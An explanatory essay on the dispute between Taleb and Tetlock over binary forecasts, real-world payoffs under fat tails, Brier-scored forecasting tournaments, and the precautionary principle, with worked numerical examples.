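# Taleb versus Tetlock on binary forecasts, real-world payoffs and forecasting tournaments

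## The 2013 joint paper and how its authors came to disagree

Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former options trader who writes about extreme events. Philip Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has measured the accuracy of political forecasts since the 1980s. In 2013 they wrote a paper on the difference between forecasting whether an event will happen and having money or lives that depend on how large it is. Both accept that the difference exists but disagree about what it implies for forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for many questions and receive scores once the outcomes are known. They argued the point in the *International Journal of Forecasting* between 2020 and 2023.

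The idea appeared before the paper, in Taleb's *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), where he recalls a meeting at the New York office of an investment house. He told the meeting there was about a 70% chance that the market would go up slightly over the next week. Someone then pointed out that he had just boasted of being short a large quantity of S&P 500 futures, a position that gains when the market falls. The investment site Dr Wealth quotes the scene in its account of the book, also titled *Fooled by Randomness*. Aure's Notes, a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, shows with an example how the forecast and the position are consistent. If the market has a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%, the expected change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3%, so anyone who owns it should expect to lose money even though it will probably rise. Taleb retold the story in *On the Statistical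 Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), with an angry manager in it, and added a saying among traders, "You do not eat forecasts".

The trader's 70% is a binary forecast, a probability that a stated event will happen, where the outcome is only yes or no. His short position is an open-ended exposure, a gain or loss that grows with the size of the event and has no close upper limit. (Taleb also treats quantities with a remote ceiling, such as the number of victims of a catastrophe, as open-ended.) To make a yes-or-no question out of a size, somebody has to choose a threshold K that the event must exceed. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, define two quantities for any such threshold. With X for the size of the event and f for its probability density, they are

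P_K = ∫ f(x) dx and G_K = ∫ g(x) f(x) dx,

where both integrals run from K upwards. P_K is the exceedance probability, the chance that X is larger than K. G_K is the tail expectation, the part of the expected loss that comes from outcomes larger than K. The function g converts size into harm, and in the simplest case g(x) = x.

In the trader's example, let X be the loss to someone who owns the market, and let K be zero. Then P_K is 0.30 and G_K is 0.30 × 10, or 3 percentage points. If the possible fall is 2% instead of 10%, P_K stays at 0.30 but G_K drops to 0.6 percentage points. The owner's expected result rises from −2.3% to +0.1%, so the same forecast supports the opposite trade.

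### Scores and fat tails

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the tournament behind the dispute, asking competing teams to forecast whether listed world events would happen. Tetlock's entry, the Good Judgment Project, drew about 2,800 volunteers, and he called the top sixty "superforecasters", as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) recounts.

Tetlock's tournaments use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that the market will rise scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rises and 0.7² = 0.49 if it falls. If 70% is the true chance, the long-run average is 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 of someone who always answers 50%. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get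 their best expected score by stating their true beliefs. A forecaster who believed 70% but announced 90% would worsen their expected score from 0.21 to 0.25. But the score doesn't depend on how far the market falls, so a 70% forecast of a rise scores 0.49 whether the market dips slightly or crashes.

Forecasters are calibrated when events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. A weather forecaster is calibrated at 30%, for example, if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. In his technical book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb calls calibration in probability "meaningless" for most businesses because their payoffs are severely skewed. His own example shows that this is too strong. If the chance of the 10% fall drops from 30% to 5%, the owner's expected result becomes +0.45%, so the trader needs to know the probability of the fall as well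 as its size.

How much the size matters depends on the tails of the distribution. A fat-tailed quantity has extremes so large that a few observations dominate the total. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) defines a fat tail as one where, for large x, the chance of exceeding x falls like x^−α, apart from a factor that varies very slowly. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. When α is 3, doubling the size divides the chance of exceeding it by eight. When α is 1, doubling the size only halves the chance, so outcomes between 1,000 and 2,000 add as much to the mean as those between 1,000,000 and 2,000,000. The sum of these contributions never stops growing, so the mean is infinite when α is 1 or below. Under a normal distribution, going from two standard deviations to four divides the chance by about 700.

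In his section of *Forecasting* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo, a statistician who often writes with Taleb, regards a quantity as unpredictable when α is 1 or below. Between 1 and 2 a mean exists, but sample averages approach it so slowly that there is often too little data to estimate it. As a cautious rule, he would treat any quantity with α up to 2.5 as unpredictable in practice. These limits apply to forecasts of a quantity's size. It may still be possible to estimate the chance that the quantity passes a given threshold, and the difference between these two tasks was central to the joint paper.

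### What the joint paper argued

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), Taleb and Tetlock called the two kinds of prediction "binaries" and "vanilla". The second name comes from options trading. A binary option with a threshold of 100 pays a fixed sum, say 1, whenever the price ends above 100. An ordinary, or vanilla, call option pays the difference between the final price and the threshold, so it pays 1 at a price of 101 and 50 at 150. Taleb and Tetlock argued that real-world exposures are mostly vanilla and therefore vulnerable to model errors and to what Taleb calls Black Swans, rare and consequential surprises, while binaries are largely immune to both. They also wrote that people confuse the two because they tend to answer an easier question in place of a hard one.

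Their plainest example is the First World War, in a passage reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*. A few observers in the early twentieth century saw that the great powers of Europe might fight, but virtually everyone failed to foresee that the war would kill twenty million people and create the conditions for a second one that killed sixty million more. In a tournament, someone who had given a European war a 90% chance would have earned a near-perfect Brier score of 0.01 on that question, whatever death toll they expected.

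Taleb reused passages of the joint paper in a later working paper of his own, *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, and added a financial example. Morgan Stanley correctly predicted the onset of the subprime crisis, but it hedged as though "crisis" meant a small drop, and it lost billions when the drop went much deeper. He also sorts common uses of yes-or-no reasoning, including several findings from psychology, by where he thinks they hold.

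| Use or finding | Justified | Questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets | Elections, sports | Revolutions, financial crashes |
| Judging by how often someone is right | Finite bets | Venture capital and other winner-take-all fields |
| "People overestimate small probabilities" | Bounded bets in a laboratory | Open-ended payoffs with fat tails |
| "People overpay for long shots" | Lotteries | Financial payoffs that accelerate with the size of the move |
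| "People dread the wrong risks" | Driving compared with flying | Terrorism compared with falls from ladders |

The table sorts cases more by payoff than by subject. Elections are in the justified column because a candidate either wins or loses. In his 2019 paper, Taleb excludes the economic effects of the result, which can be of any size. In the last row, comparing past frequencies leaves out most of what people fear, because a single terrorist attack, unlike a fall from a ladder, can kill thousands.

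Taleb makes the statistical argument with the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are so heavy (its α is 1) that it has neither a mean nor a variance. If a Cauchy variable is centred on zero, the average of a million draws has exactly the same distribution as a single draw, so taking more draws doesn't make the average any more stable. Half the time it lies more than 1 away from zero, and about 6% of the time more than 10 away. But if we record only whether each draw is above zero, the share that are settles quickly at one half. Its standard error is 5 percentage points after 100 draws and half a point after 10,000.

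This explains how forecasters in tournaments can build a solid record on yes-or-no questions in a field where nobody can predict sizes. It also means that the record carries over to sizes only if something else connects the two. The example is an easy case because its threshold is in the middle of the distribution. If the threshold were a size that only one draw in ten thousand exceeds, a hundred draws would almost always contain no such event, and even forecasts on the binary question would be hard to check.

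### From co-authors to opponents

Taleb initially admired Tetlock's work, and in *The Black Swan* (2007) he praised Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, for its evidence that political experts are poorly calibrated. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers later pointed out in *False Dichotomy Alert* that this evidence came from forecasting tournaments with Brier scores, and asked why the same method should be less convincing when it showed that some people forecast well. Their question about consistency is fair, but Taleb could answer that a test can reveal bad judgment about probabilities without showing that anyone judges losses well.

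The joint paper is dated 25 June 2013, when the IARPA tournament was running. Its authors never finished it, and in 2017 Tetlock called the synthesis "stillborn". By 2015 they were visibly at odds. In *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class III*, given to a group of scientists and entrepreneurs, Tetlock (2015) conceded that calibration is very hard to measure for events with a chance of one in a million or less. But he wanted to treat black swans as swans in varying shades of grey, some of which give early warning, and he thought the precautionary principle left people too exposed to whatever worst case someone could imagine. The quarrel also became personal. Taleb called Tetlock a "rat" on Twitter, and Tetlock blocked him there in April 2019.

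The journal exchange began with Taleb's solo paper, which he had presented at a forecasting conference in New York in October 2018 and which the *International Journal of Forecasting* published in 2020. It contains his theorem that under fat tails the tail expectation stays larger than the threshold multiplied by the probability of exceeding it, however far out the threshold lies. In July 2020, during the pandemic, Taleb and colleagues answered the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had asked for better data before drastic measures, with the paper on single point forecasts, which appeared in print in 2022. They criticized forecasts of Covid-19 that gave a single number. They also referred in passing to the "superforecasting" masquerade, and in a footnote they called it simply wrong to assess tails through "sports-like" tournaments when extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates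 extremes from the largest observations, was available.

Tetlock and colleagues replied in 2022. They noted that some readers could take "masquerade" as an accusation of fraud, and they denied setting out to assess tails, since the tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' near-term probability estimates. Taleb responded in 2023, this time with Ronald Richman, Marcos Carreira and James Sharpe, two of whom work in insurance and actuarial practice.

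By then the two sides were also disputing what the 2013 paper had meant. Tetlock and colleagues described the two research programmes as complementary and cited the joint paper as recognising this. Taleb and colleagues replied in a footnote that it says "the exact opposite", namely that the programmes are not complementary for fat-tailed variables. Taleb gave this as his reason for refusing to take part in the IARPA exercise. Tetlock says he had invited Taleb to help design forecasting exercises that would be sensitive to tail risks, and that they split over whether anyone can set priorities among catastrophes without assigning them probabilities.

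"Complementary" can mean two things here. It can mean that each method is sound in its own domain, which fits the 2013 abstract's contrast between tractable binaries and unruly vanilla exposures well enough. Taleb has not retracted the claim about binaries. In his later working paper he still writes that people can learn to be "pretty good" at binary predictions over short periods with quick feedback, as in forecasting tournaments. The word can also mean that skill in one domain helps in the other, for instance that better odds on small naval clashes give useful warning of a large war. Tetlock and colleagues rely on this second sense when they defend tournaments as a source of early warnings, but the abstract doesn't support it. Taleb and Tetlock warned there that hedging vanilla exposures with binary bets "can be disastrous", and Taleb adds in his working paper that well-meant efforts to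 improve binary forecasting can leave people "oblivious to catastrophic vanilla exposure". On fat-tailed risks, Taleb's reading is closer to the text. Tetlock partly concedes this in his 2022 paper, where he and his co-authors write that the 2013 collaboration tried and failed to integrate the two approaches.

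## Taleb's case against judging forecasters by yes-or-no scores

Taleb's solo paper of 2020 makes the formal argument by comparing the tail expectation G_K, which he calls I1, with a shortcut, K·P_K, which he calls I2. The shortcut treats every outcome above K as exactly K. He argues that risk researchers keep using I2 where they need I1. For most of the argument, he sets harm equal to size, so that g(x) = x.

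### The loss beyond the threshold

To see how far apart the two are, split any outcome x above K into K itself and the excess, x − K. The K part contributes K·P_K to the tail expectation. For the excess, imagine climbing from K to x in tiny steps. An outcome includes the step at height t only if it gets past t, which happens with probability P_t, so the expected excess is the sum of these probabilities over every height above K. That gives the identity that Taleb and colleagues state in their 2023 reply:

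G_K = K·P_K + ∫ P_x dx,

where the integral runs from K upwards. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of losing 150, a 1% chance of losing 400, and otherwise loses nothing. With K at 100, P_K is 2% and K·P_K is 2. The integral adds 50 × 2% for the stretch from 100 to 150 and 250 × 1% for the stretch from 150 to 400, which comes to 3.5. The total of 5.5 matches the direct sum, 1.5 + 4.

Dividing G_K by K·P_K gives the average size of the outcomes above K, in multiples of K. Taleb's theorem says what happens to this ratio as K moves far into the tail. Under thin tails it tends to 1, because outcomes that pass a very high threshold barely pass it. Under a power law with α above 1, it tends to α/(α − 1). For an exact Pareto distribution, the standard example of a power law, the proof is short. The chance of exceeding x is P_K·(K/x)^α, so the integral equals K·P_K/(α − 1), and adding K·P_K gives

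G_K = [α/(α − 1)]·K·P_K.

The table gives the ratio at thresholds that a variable exceeds 10%, 1% and 0.01% of the time. The Gaussian row comes from Taleb's paper, and the others follow from the standard formulas. A lognormal variable has a normally distributed logarithm, and σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm.

| Distribution | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.36 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
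| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

For a Gaussian variable, K·P_K approximates the expected loss fairly well. At α = 1.16, where 20% of people own 80% of the land, it omits about six-sevenths of the loss. The ratio in the lognormal row also falls toward 1 as K rises, but so slowly that the theorem's limit is a poor guide to the thresholds people actually use.

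When Taleb says that fat-tailed variables have no characteristic scale, he means the constant ratio shown in the Pareto rows. At α = 1.16, disasters with more than 1,000 deaths kill 7,250 people on average, and those with more than a million deaths kill 7.25 million on average. Because there is no typical disaster, he objects to treating "collapse" or "disaster" as something that either happens or doesn't, and he cites a 2019 paper co-written by Tetlock as an example. This is a good objection to loose wording, but it has less force against tournament questions, which normally state a threshold. Even those questions leave open how far the outcome will exceed the threshold.

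Uncertainty about α, which describes the shape of the tail, raises the expected loss for a given P_K because the ratio climbs steeply as α approaches 1. If α is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.3, the two ratios are 11 and 4.3, with an average of 7.7. Using the middle value of 1.2 would give a ratio of only 6.

### When the probability misleads

Taleb also gives a case in which the probability is misleading because it falls while the tail expectation rises. If a lognormal variable has a fixed mean and K equals that mean, the chance of exceeding K is Φ(−σ/2) and the tail expectation is the mean times Φ(σ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising σ from 0.5 to 2 cuts the chance of exceeding the mean from 40% to 16% but raises the tail expectation from 0.60 to 0.84 of the mean. Outcomes above the mean become rarer but much larger, averaging 5.3 times the mean instead of 1.5 times.

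Taleb compares this to venture capital, where a riskier project is less likely to succeed but pays more if it does. An investor who ranked projects by their chance of success would rank them backwards. But the result depends on the mean staying the same while the distribution widens. If the whole distribution shifts upwards, P_K and G_K rise together.

Taleb's other worked example is based on XIV, an exchange-traded note that gained when markets were calm and collapsed in February 2018 after a sudden jump in volatility. He simplifies its payoff to 1 − x² a day, where x is the day's price move in standard deviations, and supposes that the fund forecasts an average daily move below 1. In one week the moves are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.71, so the forecast is correct, and the fund earns nothing on five days and 1 on each of the other two, for a total of +2. In another week the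 price doesn't move for six days and then moves by 5. The average is again 0.71, so the forecast is still correct, but the fund earns 6 and then loses 24, for a total of −18.

The choice of question is part of the problem here. The contract pays on the square of the move, and the average squared move was 0.71 in the calm week and 3.6 in the other. A yes-or-no question about whether the average square would exceed 1 would have had different answers for the two weeks. It would have shown that the fund was going to lose money, but not how much.

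Taleb says lenders have made the same mistake. They estimated the expected loss from default by multiplying the probability of default by the part of the loan that the collateral would not cover, and they valued the collateral at its average worth. But defaults come in waves, and after the mass foreclosures of 2007 most collateral fell to about a third of its expected value. On a loan of 100 with collateral worth 90, the lender's formula gives a loss of 10 in a default. With the collateral at 30, the loss is 70. Lenders would have greatly underestimated the expected loss even if they had forecast the probability of default perfectly.

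### Why a good score settles so quickly

Each question in a tournament adds a squared error between 0 and 1 to the Brier score. The average of these errors has a finite mean, variance and higher moments, however extreme the underlying variable's values are. As questions accumulate, the average approaches a normal distribution. This is what Taleb means when he says that the Brier score is always thin-tailed. If a forecaster gives 0% to an event that then happens, the error adds only 0.002 to the average score over 500 questions. That event could still bankrupt a firm, however accurate the other 499 forecasts were.

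Unlike a yes-or-no score, a running total of profits and losses reflects the size of events, because it has the same kind of tail as the exposure. Taleb prefers it as a measure of performance, provided that counting stops at bankruptcy. However, in the 2022 paper, Taleb and colleagues calculate that a Pareto variable with α near 1.13 needs about 10^14 observations before its average is as reliable as the average of 30 draws from a normal distribution. Under fat tails, then, a lifetime is too short to tell skill from luck using profit and loss. For the M5 competition, a contest for statistical forecasting methods, Taleb suggests a compromise in which entrants would also have to predict the highest and lowest values in each series.

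Replacing the Brier score with another proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish forecasts by tail properties such as the tail index, even when forecasters report an entire distribution. Suppose the truth is thin-tailed and a forecaster mixes in one part in a million of a fat-tailed distribution. Far enough into the tail, the fat-tailed part dominates, so the forecast has the wrong tail index. But its expected score barely changes, because outcomes that extreme are so rare.

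This supports Taleb on tournaments, but it applies just as much to scoring forecasts made with his preferred methods. There are partial ways around it. Brehmer and Strokorb note that expected shortfall, such as the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, can be scored if the forecaster also states where the worst 1% begins. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) describes another method, which keeps only the largest observations, divides each by the largest one left out and finds the Pareto distribution that scores best on the results. This method recovers the tail index if the far tail is close to Pareto, but it needs a record of sizes, which yes-or-no answers don't provide.

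Taleb goes further in the abstract of the 2020 paper, saying that under some distributions a binary forecasting record is "likely to be a reverse indicator" of real performance. This is possible in the lognormal case, where someone who collects likely small gains can have a good record despite holding a terrible position. But the paper doesn't compare actual forecasters' binary records with their results, so it shows how a reversal could happen but not how often it does.

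### The charge against psychologists

Taleb uses the same arithmetic to argue that psychologists have mistaken prudence for bias. In some experiments, researchers ask people to estimate deaths from botulism, floods or tornadoes, and conclude that people overestimate rare dangers. Taleb replies that people may not separate the chance of an event from the harm it does. Someone thinking of the expected harm, G_K, will give an answer p* for which K·p* equals G_K. Under a power law, p* is α/(α − 1) times the true probability. At α = 1.1, a true probability of 1% becomes an answer of 11%, and 10% becomes 110%, an impossible probability that Taleb marks "sic" in his table.

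He adds that the "true" probability in these studies is itself an estimate, and that allowing for error in it usually makes remote events more likely. If a normal variable with a mean of 0 has a standard deviation of 1, it exceeds 3 about 0.13% of the time. If the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the chance is about 1.1%, eight times as high.

Both mechanisms are sound, but Taleb has no experimental evidence that they explain what people said. They also don't seem to explain a well-known finding by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Taleb accepts as robust, that people give too much weight to small probabilities even when the experimenter states the odds and there is a single fixed payoff. Those experiments involve no open-ended loss and no probability to estimate, so some of the overweighting must have another cause. Taleb's point about policy is stronger. An experiment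 with a fixed prize can't show that people worry too much about epidemics, and people can overestimate the chance of an event while underestimating its expected loss.

### Pandemics and extreme value theory

When α is 1 or below, the tail expectation is infinite, so the formula α/(α − 1) no longer applies. The 2022 paper by Taleb and colleagues puts pandemics in this class, based on an estimate from Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020). Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people, and fitted a curve to the roughly one-third that killed more than about 200,000. They estimated 1/α at 1.62, which gives an α of about 0.62.

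The standard error on 1.62 was 0.52, so a value of 1 or somewhat less would not be surprising. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data could make the mean finite. They also point out that it is only "apparently" infinite, since no disease can kill more people than there are. With the world's population as a cap, they calculated a mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. The calculated mean is about 100 times the threshold, so K·P_K would capture roughly 1% of the expected deaths.

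The power law is in doubt. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 events and found that a lognormal tail fits them at least as well. His estimate of α was 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths and 0.45 above 360,000, and it passed 1 at the highest thresholds. A lognormal produces this kind of drift, while a true power law should give a stable value. The records are also patchy and include only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death. Cirillo and Taleb had tested their result by repeatedly dropping a few events at random, but Corral notes that this can't correct for events that are systematically missing from the list.

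Even under Corral's lognormal fit, an epidemic that has already killed a million people has an expected final toll of about 109 million. The claim that α is below 1 is weaker than the 2022 paper suggests, but the practical warning that the threshold is a very poor guide to the expected toll holds under either curve.

Taleb and colleagues reject single-number forecasts for events like these, whose α they put well below Cirillo's cautious limit of 2.5, and recommend extreme value theory instead. The analyst sets the small events aside, fits a curve to the amounts by which the large ones exceed a high threshold, and extends the curve past the largest event on record. The curve gives a nonzero chance of an epidemic worse than the Black Death, which a simple tally of past epidemics would put at zero. The Dutch plan their dikes this way, using extreme sea levels rather than the average.

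A survival function gives the chance of exceeding each size. In the 2022 paper's remarks on tournaments, Taleb and colleagues accept that it may be forecastable when the mean isn't, but they call survival functions "essentially useless for risk management purposes". In a first version, posted on the International Institute of Forecasters' website in June 2020, Taleb (2020) had called the survival function uninformative for "any practical purpose". Even the milder wording is hard to reconcile with the method they recommend, because the tail that Cirillo and Taleb fitted is a survival function, and they derived their mean from it. They can fairly object to estimating that function at only one threshold, or only where there are past events to count.

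### Testing the claims of 2023

In their reply to Tetlock, Taleb and colleagues argue not only that P_K is not enough, but that being good at predicting it "provides no information on G_K", because a binary bet can't hedge an open-ended exposure. This doesn't follow, because a forecast of P_K can change what one should expect G_K to be even if a bet on P_K can't offset a loss whatever its size.

The Pareto formula is the simplest counterexample, because G_K is proportional to P_K when α is fixed and above 1. With K at 100 and α at 2, raising P_K from 1% to 2% doubles G_K from 2 to 4. The same holds for other distributions if the average size of the outcomes above K stays the same, since G_K always equals P_K multiplied by that average. For example, halving the chance of an epidemic that kills more than 200,000 people halves the expected deaths from such epidemics, provided their average death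 toll doesn't change.

The claim holds only if the shape of the tail varies or is unknown, which is often the case. With P_K at exactly 1% and K still at 100, G_K is 1.5 if α is 3 and 11 if α is 1.1, so a perfect forecast of the probability would leave the expected loss uncertain by a factor of about seven. In the lognormal case, where the change in shape lowers P_K and raises G_K, relying on the probability alone would be worse than ignoring it. The defensible version of the claim is that knowing P_K helps little in estimating G_K unless one also knows something about the tail.

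Work on weather forecasts supports this weaker version. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) split the reliability of a forecast for extremes into occurrence (how often the outcome passes a high threshold) and severity (how far past it goes). They show that neither is sufficient alone. In one example, a forecaster gives the right chance of passing every threshold on average, but badly underestimates the excess when an extreme occurs. In another, the severity is right, but the probability of passing the threshold can be wrong by any factor. A decision-maker with good estimates of severity would therefore still need good estimates of P_K.

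In the reply, Taleb and colleagues also show a new mathematical result for the case where the probability P_K is itself uncertain. They suppose that P_K follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with mean a/(a + b). If the underlying variable has a Pareto tail with scale L and exponent α, each probability corresponds to a threshold K = L·P_K^(−1/α). This K has a finite mean only when α exceeds 1/a, because a Beta distribution with a small a puts considerable weight on probabilities close to zero, which correspond to enormous thresholds. With α at 1, lowering the probability from 1% to 0.1% makes K ten times as large.

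They conclude that the error in the probability can be "small and controlled" while the error in the size is infinite. Whether this is true depends on what counts as small. A Beta(1, 99) distribution has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so the error is small in absolute terms but as large as the estimate. The implied K then has an infinite mean for any α up to 1, including the 0.62 estimated for pandemics. A Beta(10, 990) distribution has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, and its implied K has a finite mean for any α above 0.1.

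The result also concerns a different task from tournament forecasting. An engineer who wants a dike with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being overtopped by the sea each year starts from the probability and has to find the height. A modest error about very small probabilities can enormously increase the required height. Tournament forecasters are given K and estimate P_K, so their error can't exceed 1. If α is known and above 1, a 20% error in P_K produces a 20% error in G_K.

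## Tetlock's reply and the evidence on forecasting rare events

Tetlock and colleagues said in their defence in 2022 that they had never set out to assess tails, which fits the way IARPA chose its questions. The agency needed questions that would resolve soon and give forecasters quick feedback. The question writers looked for events they thought 10% to 90% likely, such as the fall of the Assad regime in 2013. They avoided questions on which hardly anyone could beat chance, such as whether the S&P 500 would rise the next day, and questions that everyone would get right, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day.

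Over four years and more than 400 questions, the Good Judgment Project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of IARPA's control group, rival research teams and a prediction market whose traders were intelligence analysts with access to classified information. If a comparison group scored 0.20, for example, the project would have scored between 0.06 and 0.15. This is good evidence of skill, but only for the kind of question IARPA asked.

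Tetlock and colleagues compare Taleb's dismissal of the project to writing off scientists who improve people's eyesight by 30% because nobody can yet see predators miles away. They think better short-range forecasts can also help with distant dangers by picking up early warnings, but they give no data on how often this happens.

### Hits and false alarms

Tetlock and colleagues use signal detection theory to show how the two research programmes could fit together. The theory distinguishes between how well people can tell real threats from harmless cases and how readily they raise the alarm. The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. If forecasters raise the alarm whenever their estimate passes a cut-off, lowering the cut-off catches more real threats but also produces more false alarms. Plotting the hit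 rate against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off gives a curve, which is higher for more accurate forecasters.

The curves in the 2022 reply are hypothetical, with levels of skill that roughly match the tournament results. To catch 50% of real threats, superforecasters have to accept false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters in 31%. To catch 84%, superforecasters have to accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters in about two-thirds. More accurate forecasters can catch the same share of threats with fewer false alarms, but how many false alarms to accept depends on values. A government that fears missing a threat more than wasting money will choose a low cut-off for raising the alarm, and Tetlock and colleagues see Taleb's programme as an argument for doing so.

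However, the curve doesn't show what share of alarms are real, because that depends on how common real threats are. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 possible threats is real, and that superforecasters raise an alarm for 84% of the real threats and 50% of the others. For every 1,000 possible threats, they would raise an average of 0.84 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 600 would be true. For ordinary forecasters with the same hit rate, about one alarm in 800 would be true. If 30% of the threats were real, as on a typical tournament question, about 42% of the superforecasters' alarms would be true.

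Even if only one alarm in 600 is true, acting on every alarm is worthwhile if the precaution always works and the disaster would cost more than 600 times as much as the precaution. But checking this requires estimating the size of the disaster, which is hard under fat tails. Tetlock and colleagues treat the cut-off for acting as a value judgment for policymakers, although it also depends on a factual estimate of the tail.

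Taleb and colleagues reject the framework altogether, saying that the language of "false positives" suits medicine but not insurance. They had already argued in their 2022 paper that nobody can verify whether an alarm system is optimal when α is 2 or below, because the averages settle too slowly or not at all. This is true of the harm from a missed disaster but not of the hit rate, which always lies between 0 and 1 and is therefore thin-tailed, like a Brier score.

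### Precaution without probabilities

Tetlock and colleagues have a better argument when they ask how anyone can decide which threats deserve precautions without judging their probability. Taleb and colleagues had written that some risk claims are frivolous, just as some lawsuits are. But calling a claim frivolous gives it a low probability, even if nobody writes down a number. Without some way to filter claims, anyone with a frightening story could block a technology. Tetlock and colleagues mention genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth. On Twitter in May 2020, Tetlock suggested that both sides in such disputes should make short-term forecasts on the key issues and stake their credibility on the results.

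Taleb decides which risks call for precaution by how they cause harm, not by how probable the harm is. In the 2022 paper, he and his colleagues limit their precautionary rule to systemic risks that multiply, meaning each case of harm can cause more. An infected person can infect others, whereas a car crash doesn't cause crashes in the next town. When such a risk threatens survival, they demand evidence that it is harmless and don't wait for evidence of harm. They also argue that uncertainty strengthens the case for acting, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off the plane before takeoff.

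An outbreak that grows at a continuous rate r per day multiplies by e^(rt) in t days. At a rate of 0.2, one case becomes about 400 in 30 days. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, one case becomes either about 20 or about 8,100, for an average of about 4,060. The average growth rate is still 0.2, but the expected number of cases is about ten times as high. Uncertainty about the growth rate is therefore a reason to act early in an epidemic, when action is still inexpensive, even without a precise probability.

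But governments would still need probabilities to set priorities. Many things could start a process that multiplies, and no government can afford full protection against all of them. Governments may also be unsure whether a particular technology could start one. They can't rank threats by expected loss if it is infinite, because halving a threat's probability would leave its expected loss infinite. If the world's population caps the loss, the expected loss becomes finite and depends on the probability again.

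Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that halving a 1-in-1,000 risk is better than halving a 1-in-100,000 risk. They add that Taleb's alternative to forecasting, which is to make institutions "antifragile" so that they benefit from shocks, is too expensive to apply everywhere. Tetlock is right that choosing where to apply it involves at least a tacit probability. But a rough estimate would often be enough for that choice, and tournaments mostly reward much finer distinctions.

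### Do better estimates change decisions?

In 2023, Taleb and colleagues asked whether Tetlock could prove that refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter in any practical situation. Tetlock and colleagues had used an example more favourable to their case, asking what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if CIA briefings on early warning signs had raised his estimate of the chance of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10%.

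A simple model can account for both examples. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C/L. If the precaution costs $5 billion and the loss would be $100 billion, the cut-off is 5%. Raising the forecast from 1% to 10% then changes the decision, but raising it from 15% to 17% doesn't, because the precaution was already worth taking. If the precaution cost $16 billion, raising the forecast from 15% to 17% would change the decision, but the expected gain from acting on it would be only $1 billion.

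But that gain grows with the loss. If the loss were $10 trillion, two percentage points would be worth $200 billion, which could justify a much larger precaution. Small changes in probability are therefore more valuable for the huge losses Taleb stresses, provided the estimates are accurate enough to detect them. Neither example is evidence about real decisions, because Tetlock and colleagues don't show that trained forecasters would have reached 10% in 2019, and Taleb and colleagues don't show that real decisions are rarely close to the cut-off.

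Tetlock and colleagues also challenged Taleb to publish the results of his hedging strategies. Taleb replied that qualified investors could see audited returns and that a single track record couldn't settle a mathematical question. He then asked why the superforecasters weren't rich if they were so good, an argument that also relies on financial results as evidence.

Taleb and colleagues add that the decision-makers they have met in their work on risk and insurance mostly struggle to use probabilities. Some people who work on forecasting have similar worries. A forum post, *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, cites a paper in *Intelligence and National Security* that called decision-makers' lack of interest in probability estimates the "most fundamental" issue. The head of the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, is a former British Treasury adviser who wrote a post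 titled *why forecasting fails decision makers*.

The argument became sharper when *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026) appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good with limited resources. The writer pointed out that charities can count the lives they have saved from malaria, while forecasters have little evidence that they have improved decisions. Defenders of forecasting replied that much of its influence on governments and companies is confidential. That may be so, but outsiders can't check it, and Taleb's question about practical benefits still has no good public answer.

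### Why skill on rare events is hard to test

Tetlock and colleagues concede there are "sound statistical reasons" to expect the gains from their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer. They add that nobody has tested at what point the gains disappear. A test would be difficult because so few rare events occur.

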